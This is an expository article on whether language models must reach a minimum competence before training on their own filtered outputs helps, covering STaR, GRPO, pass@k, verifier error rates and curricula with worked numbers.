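# Competence thresholds for language models that train on their own outputs

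## How a model is trained on its own outputs

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model on text that people wrote. In a later stage, called self-training, the model produces answers to a large number of questions, some procedure selects the good ones, and further training on those answers makes similar answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

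Training a model on its own outputs is attractive partly because worked solutions by experts are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that human feedback may become less informative once a model matches the people giving it. Their definition of self-improvement allows outside help, such as a proof checker or a second model that judges the outputs, as long as the loop runs without a person.

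Some models have improved a great deal by training on their own outputs, others have not improved, and some have become worse. One explanation, nearly as old as the method, is that a model must reach a minimum level of competence, called a competence threshold, before this training can help. It is less clear what kind of competence the model needs, and the answer depends on how the training loop works.

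### One round of the loop

The base model is the model before the loop begins. Each round of the loop has three steps: generating outputs, selecting among them, and updating the model on the selected outputs.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the sum 48 + 37, showing its working each time. One attempt adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 85. Two leave out the carry and get 75. The last writes the column sums side by side and gets 715. Only the first matches the answer key, so the training procedure keeps it and discards the others. The update then adjusts the network's weights so that each token of the correct attempt becomes a little more probable in its context. The model had perhaps a one-in-four chance of getting this sum right, and now it might have one in three. The step "8 + 7, write 5, carry 1" also appears in many other sums, so the model probably gets better at 58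 + 27 too.

Selection causes most of the change in the model. If the developers skipped it and trained on all four attempts, in the proportions in which the model produces them, the expected change would be zero. The samples would already match the model's distribution, so any change would come from random drift.

### STaR and the first threshold claim

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this cycle into a procedure for language models. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". The procedure needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked reasoning, and a handful of worked examples (ten, say). It runs as follows:

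1. Show the current model the worked examples and then a question. The model writes its reasoning (a "rationale") and an answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the known one. Nothing checks the reasoning itself.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the right answer supplied as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, store it without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. This is "rationalization".
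4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept. Starting over from the original each time, instead of from the latest version, guards against overfitting.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

The third step is there because of a gap in the rest. Zelikman and colleagues show that, without rationalization, the procedure approximates a standard policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise expected reward:

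∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer is correct) · ∇ log p(rationale, answer | question) ]

The factor 1(·) equals one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so a failed attempt adds nothing to the sum. If the model fails every question, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves some of the questions keeps learning until it stops solving new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On two-digit addition, the prompted model was right less than 1 percent of the time. One round of training with rationalization raised this to 32 percent. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a version trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning. Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at sums of each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. On CommonsenseQA,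 a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.6 percent to 68.8 percent without rationalization and 72.5 percent with it, close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model thirty times larger. Accuracy on grade-school word problems rose much less, from 3.1 percent to 10.7 percent.

In the same paper's conclusion, Zelikman and colleagues write that few-shot performance must be above chance for the first round to succeed, which implies that the model "must be big enough to have some reasoning capabilities". Their evidence is that GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. They also warn about tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions, because a lot of bad reasoning passes when only the final answer is checked. This already happens to some extent on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right one time in five.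 When asked what a small dog would bark up after a squirrel ran home, for example, the model correctly answered "tree", but its reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs. Drawing more varied samples produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working degenerated into nonsense.

The GPT-2 remark is a single sentence without figures, and it doesn't separate a model's size from its initial accuracy. Two later experiments do. In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) reset GPT-2's weights and trained it afresh on deliberately noisy solutions, which let them control how often it got each reasoning step right. One task had three steps with 64 possible outcomes each. They set accuracy on the first step to chance, 1 in 64, and aimed for about 21 percent on the other two. A simplified version of STaR without hints then brought GPT-2 to near-perfect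 accuracy, but it failed to do so when two steps started at chance. This matches their theorem that, for an idealized learner, the loop works if the model beats random guessing at every step or at all but one. When two steps are at chance, neither is more likely to be correct in solutions that reach the right answer, so filtering for those solutions doesn't improve either step. The set-up is easier than free-form writing, where a model can make many errors that are impossible here because it is restricted to a fixed set of valid outcomes. Still, the network that failed in 2022 was evidently not too small to learn this way.

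Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used an even smaller model, with 14 million parameters. They first taught it addition of up to 16 digits (written in reverse, units first) from 2 million labelled examples. In each later round, the model labelled 50,000 sums one digit longer than before and trained on its own labels, eventually reaching near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. This loop worked without a filter because the model gave its most probable answer to problems only slightly harder than those it had mastered, so nearly all the labels were right. On multiplication and mazes, the unfiltered loop failed as errors accumulated, and Lee and colleagues had to add simple filters.

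### Search, and comparison within a group

Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by expert iteration, a method for board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) paired a fast "apprentice" with a slow "expert". The apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move immediately. The expert is a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations from a position and picks the move it explored most. Each round, the apprentice plays itself to produce positions, the expert finds better moves for them, and the apprentice trains to imitate those moves. The improved apprentice then steers the next search toward promising lines.

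Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. A search guided by a trained network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the plain search's simulations won only 56 percent. The gain from a round depends on how much better the search plays than the network and how much of that lead the network learns by imitation. If the search plays no better, the network gains nothing by imitating it. In Hex, search helps even an untrained network, because every finished game has a winner determined by the rules, and the full system did learn from scratch. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero, successor to AlphaGo Zero, has the same design, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. STaR is a related method that takes less computation,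 replacing the search with an answer key and a second try with a hint.

The other main family is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by numerical reward. Its best-known form for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work. Each answer receives a reward r, and its "advantage" is that reward compared with the rest of the group:

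A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. Suppose a group has eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one were right, its advantage would be +2.65. GRPO thus gives the most weight to rare correct answers and also learns from wrong ones, whereas STaR weights every kept answer equally and ignores the rest. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on correct answers alone in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the fine-tuned model generated new answers during training.

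If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) points out that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards learns nothing from such a group. STaR, though far simpler, has the same limitation. GRPO also learns nothing when all eight answers are right. A common variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, therefore trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

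### Success rate, pass@k and the verifier

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. Averaged over a set of problems it is called pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which OpenAI's Codex model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

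| Problem | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (p = 0.17) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| C (p = 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

On their full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8 percent with one sample and 70.2 percent with a hundred. (Putting a measured p into the formula gives a biased estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw n = 200 samples, count the c correct ones and average 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.)

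When a model's pass@k is higher than its pass@1, extra samples yield good answers that it could train on, but only if there is a way to find them. This is the job of the verifier, which is whatever decides which outputs count as good. In the Codex work it was a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its results. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, using the tests to pick one solved 77.5 percent, while choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability solved 44.5 percent. Going by the model's own confidence therefore left unsolved more than two-fifths of the problems that the tests could solve from the same samples.

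Pass@k also helps show what training has changed. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer but left pass@k unchanged. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but there was no evidence that it could solve new ones.

### Where the signal comes from

Self-training methods differ most in who or what verifies the outputs. An external check is a verifier whose verdict does not depend on the model being trained, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a test suite. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe training against checkable rewards as central to the reasoning gains of recent models, and name DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. External checks stay equally strict as the model improves, but they can be incomplete. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for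 One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with verifiers that can reliably reject a visible failure but cannot certify a success.

Without an external check, the training signal has to come from the model itself. The model may grade its own answers, as in self-rewarding models, or the reward may be its confidence. The reward may also go to whichever answer the model gives most often, on the assumption that agreement among samples is a sign of correctness. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists many variants of each method and describes when label-free training works as an open question.

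The remaining group, games and self-set tasks, overlaps with the others. In a game, the rules decide who won. A model that writes its own exercises has a supply of questions but still needs a way to check its answers. When classifying these systems, He and colleagues count Absolute Zero as externally verified because it runs programs to check its answers, but not R-Zero, which uses a majority vote.

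### Several questions in one

"Is there a threshold?" can mean at least four things, and a loop may pass on one and fail on another.

A model may be unable to start learning from its own outputs on a task it never solves. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Denser rewards, finer credit assignment and incentives for diversity all failed, but the model began to learn when easy instances were mixed in. It is hard to establish that a success rate is truly zero, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent will fail 64 times in a row about half the time. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection* started with software tasks that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained the model on its own written reviews of those failures. After 40 updates, the model's success rates on two of the tasks were 1.75 and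 3.29 percent.

When the reward comes from the model itself, the loop always has something to train on, so even a weak model can start. The training can then improve the model or degrade it. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters without answer labels and found that the weaker ones often performed worse afterward.

A model can improve in every round of training on its own outputs but gain less each time. *DeepSeekMath* reports that when GRPO was repeated over multiple rounds, the first round helped most. Lee and colleagues instead saw progress speed up as training continued on some of their synthetic tasks.

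Chang and colleagues' theorem predicts an abrupt change at the threshold, with eventual perfection on one side and no change in performance on the other. The change was less abrupt in their experiment. GPT-2's score still rose somewhat with two steps at chance, because real training exaggerates whatever is most common in the data, which the theorem's idealized learner does not do. Competence itself does not have to jump as models grow either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, both pass@1 and pass@100 rose smoothly with model size. A sudden change in what self-training achieves could therefore come from the self-training loop, even where the base models' competence differs only gradually.

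## How often the model must already succeed

If the verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, training only requires that the model produce correct answers often enough to use. Real verifiers make mistakes, which add a separate condition to the loop.

### The price of a rare success

For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with pass@k, and for a method like STaR one correct answer is enough. GRPO also needs a wrong answer in the same group. All G answers in a group are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

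1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, the numbers are as follows:

| Success rate p | Groups with mixed results | Average samples per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |

At p = 0.001, the developer generates about 125 groups for each one that changes the model. Larger groups don't reduce the total number of samples needed. A group of 80 is mixed about 8 percent of the time but takes ten times as many samples, so the developer still needs around 1,000 samples for each mixed group. These are averages, and a high chance of getting a usable signal takes more samples. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a problem with p = 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average to give GRPO a usable signal, but about 229 for a 90 percent chance of one.

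A model can start training on its own outputs at any success rate p above zero, but it needs roughly 1/p samples per success. The practical threshold depends on the computing budget. A developer who can run 100 attempts per problem can use problems that the model solves 1 percent of the time, and one who can run 10,000 can use problems that it solves 0.01 percent of the time.

Many problems are too hard for a model to solve even once in an ordinary number of attempts. *POPE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved fewer than half the problems in the training set DAPO-MATH-17K when given 32 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the chosen task at all. It suggests using an easier task, using a curriculum,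 and checking before training for groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures.

An average accuracy can hide this problem. A model that scores 10 percent on a set of problems may solve each of them one time in ten, in which case 57 percent of its groups of eight are mixed. Or it may solve a tenth of them every time and the rest never, in which case no group is mixed. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that problem selection can move the sampling effort to problems that have a gradient, but cannot create a gradient where p = 0.

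### Slow starts and the trap at zero

How quickly the model improves also depends on where it starts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for this by dividing the possible answers to a problem into correct and wrong ones. Written for the share q of correct answers, and assuming a perfect verifier and very large groups, it is

dq/dt = η [q(1 − q)]^(3/2)

where t is training time and η sets the pace of learning. The power 3/2 combines three effects. An update contrasts correct answers with wrong ones, and its strength is proportional to q(1 − q), which is small when either kind is rare. The update acts on the log-odds of a correct answer, and a given shift in log-odds changes q by an amount that is again proportional to q(1 − q). GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), which strengthens the signal from rare successes and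 takes back half a power.

Learning is fastest at q = 0.5. At q = 0.01 it is about 127 times slower, and at q = 0.001 nearly 4,000 times slower. Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach q = 0.5 from a starting value q₀:

t = (2/η) · (1 − 2q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

The time required is 5.3/η when q starts at 0.1, 19.7/η when it starts at 0.01 and 63.2/η when it starts at 0.001. In the last case, q takes more than two-thirds of that time to reach 0.01. Accuracy in such a run looks flat on a chart for a long time and then climbs steeply, although the same smooth equation describes the whole run.

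Early progress is slower than in the equation when groups are small. With q = 0.001, each correct answer in a very large group would have an advantage of about 32. A lone correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of only 2.65, which makes early progress about twelve times slower.

At q = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so q stays at zero however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen reasoning that the base model already produces, but cannot reliably take it further. Experiments with prolonged training have put that claim in dispute. The argument is strict only for a single problem with a fixed reward, and the equation leaves out the possibility that training on one problem raises the success rate on another. A language model also gives almost any text some small probability, so "zero" usually means that successes are too rare to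 find in a practical number of samples.

### Correct answers reached by luck

Even with a perfect answer key, a success rate above zero is not always enough, because a model can reach the right answer by chance. Chang and colleagues' theorem on STaR covers this case. They measure the model's skill at a reasoning step with a number δ, which is 0 for random guessing and approaches 1 for perfect reasoning. If the step has M possible outcomes, the model gets it right with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M.

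In their simplest example, a solution has two steps with two possible outcomes each, and two errors cancel out. Let δ be 0.2 at both steps, so that the model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It gets both right in 36 percent of its solutions and both wrong in 16 percent, so 52 percent end in the correct answer. Among those, the steps are right in 36 out of 52, or 69 percent. A model that learns this distribution exactly now has a step accuracy of 69 percent, and two more rounds bring it to 84 and then 96 percent. The general rule for this example is

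new δ = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂)

The loop needs a success rate above chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random is correct 50 percent of the time. Its accepted solutions contain as many double errors as correct derivations, so training on them changes nothing, whereas a success rate of 52 percent leads to near-perfection. When the answer is a large number, random guesses are almost never correct, so almost any success rate above zero is above chance.

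In longer solutions, the training signal for a weak step also depends on the other steps. Chang and colleagues show that when one step starts at chance, its δ after the first round equals the product of the δ values of all the other steps. If four other steps each have δ = 0.2, the product is 0.0016. The theorem still guarantees eventual success from there, but in a real run with limited samples, such a small signal would be hard to distinguish from noise.

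Lucky answers make up a larger share of the successes on hard problems. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning behind correct answers, and found that favouring harder problems increased flawed reasoning by 9 percent on average. Their method puts the problems the model has practised least at the front of a queue, but updates the queue more slowly while the model is weak. If the model's training accuracy in a round is 30 percent, only 9 percent of the problems it attempted (the square of 30 percent) move back in the queue. The rest keep their place and return in the next round, which leaves more easy problems in the mix. The method had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks tested, and used 58.6 percent less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. It did not remove the threshold, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems,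 none of the STaR variants they tested improved Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

### Better models keep more data

A theory presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 connects the success rate to the amount of training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, consider a loop like STaR without hints, with one sampled answer to each of n questions. A model with accuracy x keeps about n·x answers. A better model therefore trains on more data, which in turn makes the next model better. Without some small correction terms, their guarantee for the next round is

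next accuracy ≥ 1 − K/√(n·x)

where K is larger when the training has more candidate models to choose among, and when one demands more certainty from the guarantee.

If K/√n is 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy is higher than the current accuracy when x is between 4.4 and 77 percent. Below that range, the model keeps too few correct answers to learn from reliably, and above it, the model's current accuracy already exceeds the guaranteed accuracy. With four times as many questions, K/√n falls to 0.1 and the range widens to between 1.0 and 89 percent. If K/√n is above about 0.385, there is no such range. The guaranteed accuracy is a lower bound, so a model outside the range may still improve.

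To test the theory, Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of the loop with six models on GSM8K and on easy problems from a second collection, DeepMind Mathematics. Accuracies before and after, in percent, were:

| Base model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
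| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

The smallest model gained nothing when it started at 3 percent accuracy but nearly doubled its accuracy when it started at 19 percent, so the threshold depends on both the model and the task. The two losses on GSM8K are half a point or less, so it is safer to read them as no improvement than as harm. In a separate experiment on finding shortest paths in graphs, however, training became unstable on harder versions of the task, and in some runs the 1-billion-parameter model lost all its ability at some path lengths.

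The budget mattered as much as the theory suggests. Qwen3-8B started each run at 27.5 percent on GSM8K. Its score fell to 23.5 percent with 600 questions per round, but rose to 28.1 percent with 1,200 and 30.7 percent with 2,400. Sampling up to 16 answers per question instead of one raised it to 32.9 percent. The same model with the same initial success rate can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on the budget.

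The theory also explains why training on easy problems first can help. Training on an easy level raises the model's accuracy on the next level, which may bring that level into the workable range. If the next level is much harder, it stays out of range, and if the levels are nearly alike, the order hardly matters. Liu and colleagues compared schedules for Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of problems from DeepMind Mathematics. In nine of the ten, the best schedule moved from easy to hard but kept some problems of every difficulty in each round. On sums with several terms, this kind of schedule ended 17.1 points above a constant mixture, while a strict progression from easy to hard ended 10.6 points above it. On finding the nearest integer root, the strict progression ended 6.6 points below the mixture. A curriculum also needs a large enough budget. On the shortest-path task, it generally began to beat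 the mixture only at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

### Hints and partial solutions

When the model almost never solves a problem, a developer can make the problem easier during training. STaR's rationalization did this by providing the answer, and many methods from 2026 provide part of the solution instead. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a competition problem: find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The two numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second only if b + 7 divides 56, so the bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. The model receives a hint only during training, and the hint summarizes intermediate steps like these without stating the result.

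*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints. This model writes a hint only when every answer in a group is wrong, using the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. The method scores each hint on whether it leads to some correct answers and on how well what is learned with the hint should carry over to the question without it. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Baidu also uses hints to train its large commercial model, adding partial reasoning to hard questions and revealing less of it as training goes on.

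A hint raises the model's success rate on a changed problem, but the developer wants success on the original one. A model can become good at finishing a solution from the halfway point without learning how to reach that point. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) raises this objection to several recent methods that train on the hinted question as if it were the real task, and notes that the two can differ substantially when the hint carries a lot of information. Very small hints avoid most of this problem but may leave the success rate too low to be useful. Training the model to copy full solutions may not work either. *POPE* found that known solutions can be ineffective to imitate but still useful for guiding a model's own attempts at hard problems.

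### Partial credit and easier tasks

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on tasks that a model never solves. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

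Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Over the 100 test puzzles that would be 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about 0.03 percent. Plain GRPO, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, made no progress when only a perfect program earned a reward.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Failing programs differ in how many cases they pass, so rewards now varied within each group, which gave GRPO a training signal. On its own, this graded reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct. They next used it only as a warm-up before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent. It then rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially the whole test set.

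The partial credit apparently raised the model's success rate enough for sampling to detect successes, after which the ordinary reward took over. This is compatible with the trap at zero, because changing the reward changes which outputs count as successes. Sun and colleagues may be right that the abrupt rise marks the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but the learning equation also produces a long stretch below 1 percent followed by a steep climb, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of a sudden discovery. They shortened the flat stretch by saving correct programs and reusing them in later groups, although training then converged more slowly. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also made the rise come earlier, but made training less stable.

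Partial credit doesn't always lead to a full solution. On a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, the share of test cases passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a perfect program. Denser rewards also failed to produce full solutions in the graph-search experiments in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* A graded reward presumably works only if higher-scoring attempts are closer to a complete solution, but a program can pass many tests with a shortcut that the model would later have to abandon.

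Easy problems seem to help a model learn hard ones when they exercise the skill that the hard ones require. Adding easier instances worked in the graph-search experiments, but *POPE* reports that a model trained on easy and hard mathematics problems together improves quickly on the easy ones and often stalls or gets worse on the hard ones. DELTA offers a likely explanation for the difference. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns of colours, but its success rate stayed low when they involved reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The easier graph-search problems were instances of the same task as the hard ones, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common except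 their subject.

### DeepSeek's smaller models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning on worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The starting accuracy was comfortably high enough for training, which used 16 answers per question. At a success rate of 15.6 percent, a group of 16 contains both correct and incorrect answers 93 percent of the time.

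The latest version of the paper adds that DeepSeek first tried two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion that uses only some of them for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

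A very low success rate is one possible cause, but the account of these runs does not give the starting rates needed to check this. The models' behaviour fits that explanation poorly. A model that never succeeds gets no gradient from the answer check, so its reward and behaviour should stay flat, as in the run with 156 steps of zero reward. These models' answers became longer, so they seem to have received some signal without being able to turn longer reasoning into better answers. The signal may not have come from correct answers, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training also rewarded the right format, with the same weight as accuracy.

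That format reward could itself have harmed training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that many base models cannot reliably follow a rule such as putting the final answer in a box, so a strict format reward penalizes correct solutions. In its experiments, training focused on the format, and the model failed to learn to answer correctly and eventually collapsed. A weak model can therefore be rewarded much less often than it answers correctly. It is unknown whether this happened in DeepSeek's small runs.

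Size alone is not a convincing explanation, because *DeepSeek-R1* contains a counterexample. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, while the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9 percent. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out before the first reasoning models, so it could not have learned long reasoning from their outputs. Small models can also use long reasoning after being fine-tuned on examples of it. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 55.5 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent.

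Pretraining is a better candidate. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), says that the large base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Qwen2-Math-7B had a similar advantage at a much smaller size. The two models that failed may have solved some problems with short answers but produced almost no long solutions worth reinforcing. If so, their overall success rate could have been well above zero while their success rate with extended reasoning, which was the rate that mattered, was close to zero.

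## How accurate the check on its outputs must be

Unit tests miss bugs, answer checkers reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, and language models acting as judges approve wrong answers. Two numbers describe these mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

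### What filtering does to accuracy

Suppose a model is right with probability p and trains only on the answers that the verifier accepts. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted answers that are correct:

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If a model is right 20 percent of the time, a verifier with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 accepts 16 of the 20 correct answers in every 100. If the verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is 0.6, it also accepts 48 of the 80 wrong answers, so 16 of the 64 accepted answers are correct, or 25 percent. If its FPR is 0.9, it accepts 72 wrong answers, and only 16 of the 88 accepted answers are correct, or 18 percent. With an FPR of 0.9, filtering lowers the quality of the data, even though the verifier accepts most of the correct answers.

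The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR/FPR

Filtering raises accuracy exactly when TPR is greater than FPR, whether the model starts at 1 percent or at 90 percent, because the factor TPR/FPR does not include the starting accuracy. If a model copied the accepted answers perfectly and both rates stayed the same, the first verifier would multiply the odds by 4/3 in every round. Accuracy would pass 50 percent after five rounds and 90 percent after thirteen. With the second verifier, accuracy would fall to about 5 percent after thirteen rounds.

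The difference TPR − FPR is Youden's index, J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. The two verifiers above have J = 0.2 and J = −0.1. The sign of J determines whether filtering raises or lowers the share of correct answers, but the size of J does not determine by how much. A verifier that accepts 30 percent of correct answers and no wrong ones has J = 0.3 and produces a small training set with no errors. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70 percent of wrong ones also has J = 0.3, but it raises a 20 percent share of correct answers only to 26 percent.

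### The transition at J = 0

GRPO learns from rejected answers as well as accepted ones, but Rad and colleagues show that it changes direction at the same point. Let q again be the share of correct answers to a problem. (Rad and colleagues write their equations for the share of wrong answers, 1 − q, which is equivalent.) The average reward in a very large group is

m = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR

and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). A correct answer earns TPR on average, so its expected advantage is (TPR − m)/σ. For a wrong answer it is (FPR − m)/σ. The gap between the two is J/σ, which leads to

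dq/dt = η · (J/σ) · [q(1 − q)]²

For any q between 0 and 1, J is the only term on the right that can be negative. The share of wrong answers therefore shrinks if J is positive, grows if J is negative and only drifts at random if J is zero. With the first verifier above and q = 0.2, the expected advantage is +0.33 for a correct answer and −0.08 for a wrong one. With the second verifier, it is −0.25 for a correct answer and +0.06 for a wrong one, so training makes mistakes more likely.

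To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The base model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
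|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Every change went in the direction the theory predicts. The equation also explains why the stricter of the two verifiers with J = 0.3 did better, because at 13 percent accuracy σ is smaller when the verifier accepts few answers, so each accepted answer counts for more. It does not explain the last row, where a verifier slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, even though the equation predicts that this change should be the slowest of those with nonzero J. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, and that their software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

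### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate". As long as J is positive, noise slows training but does not change the model's final accuracy. At q = 0.2, for example, learning is six times slower with the J = 0.2 verifier than with a perfect one. Their experiment cannot confirm that the final accuracy is the same, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

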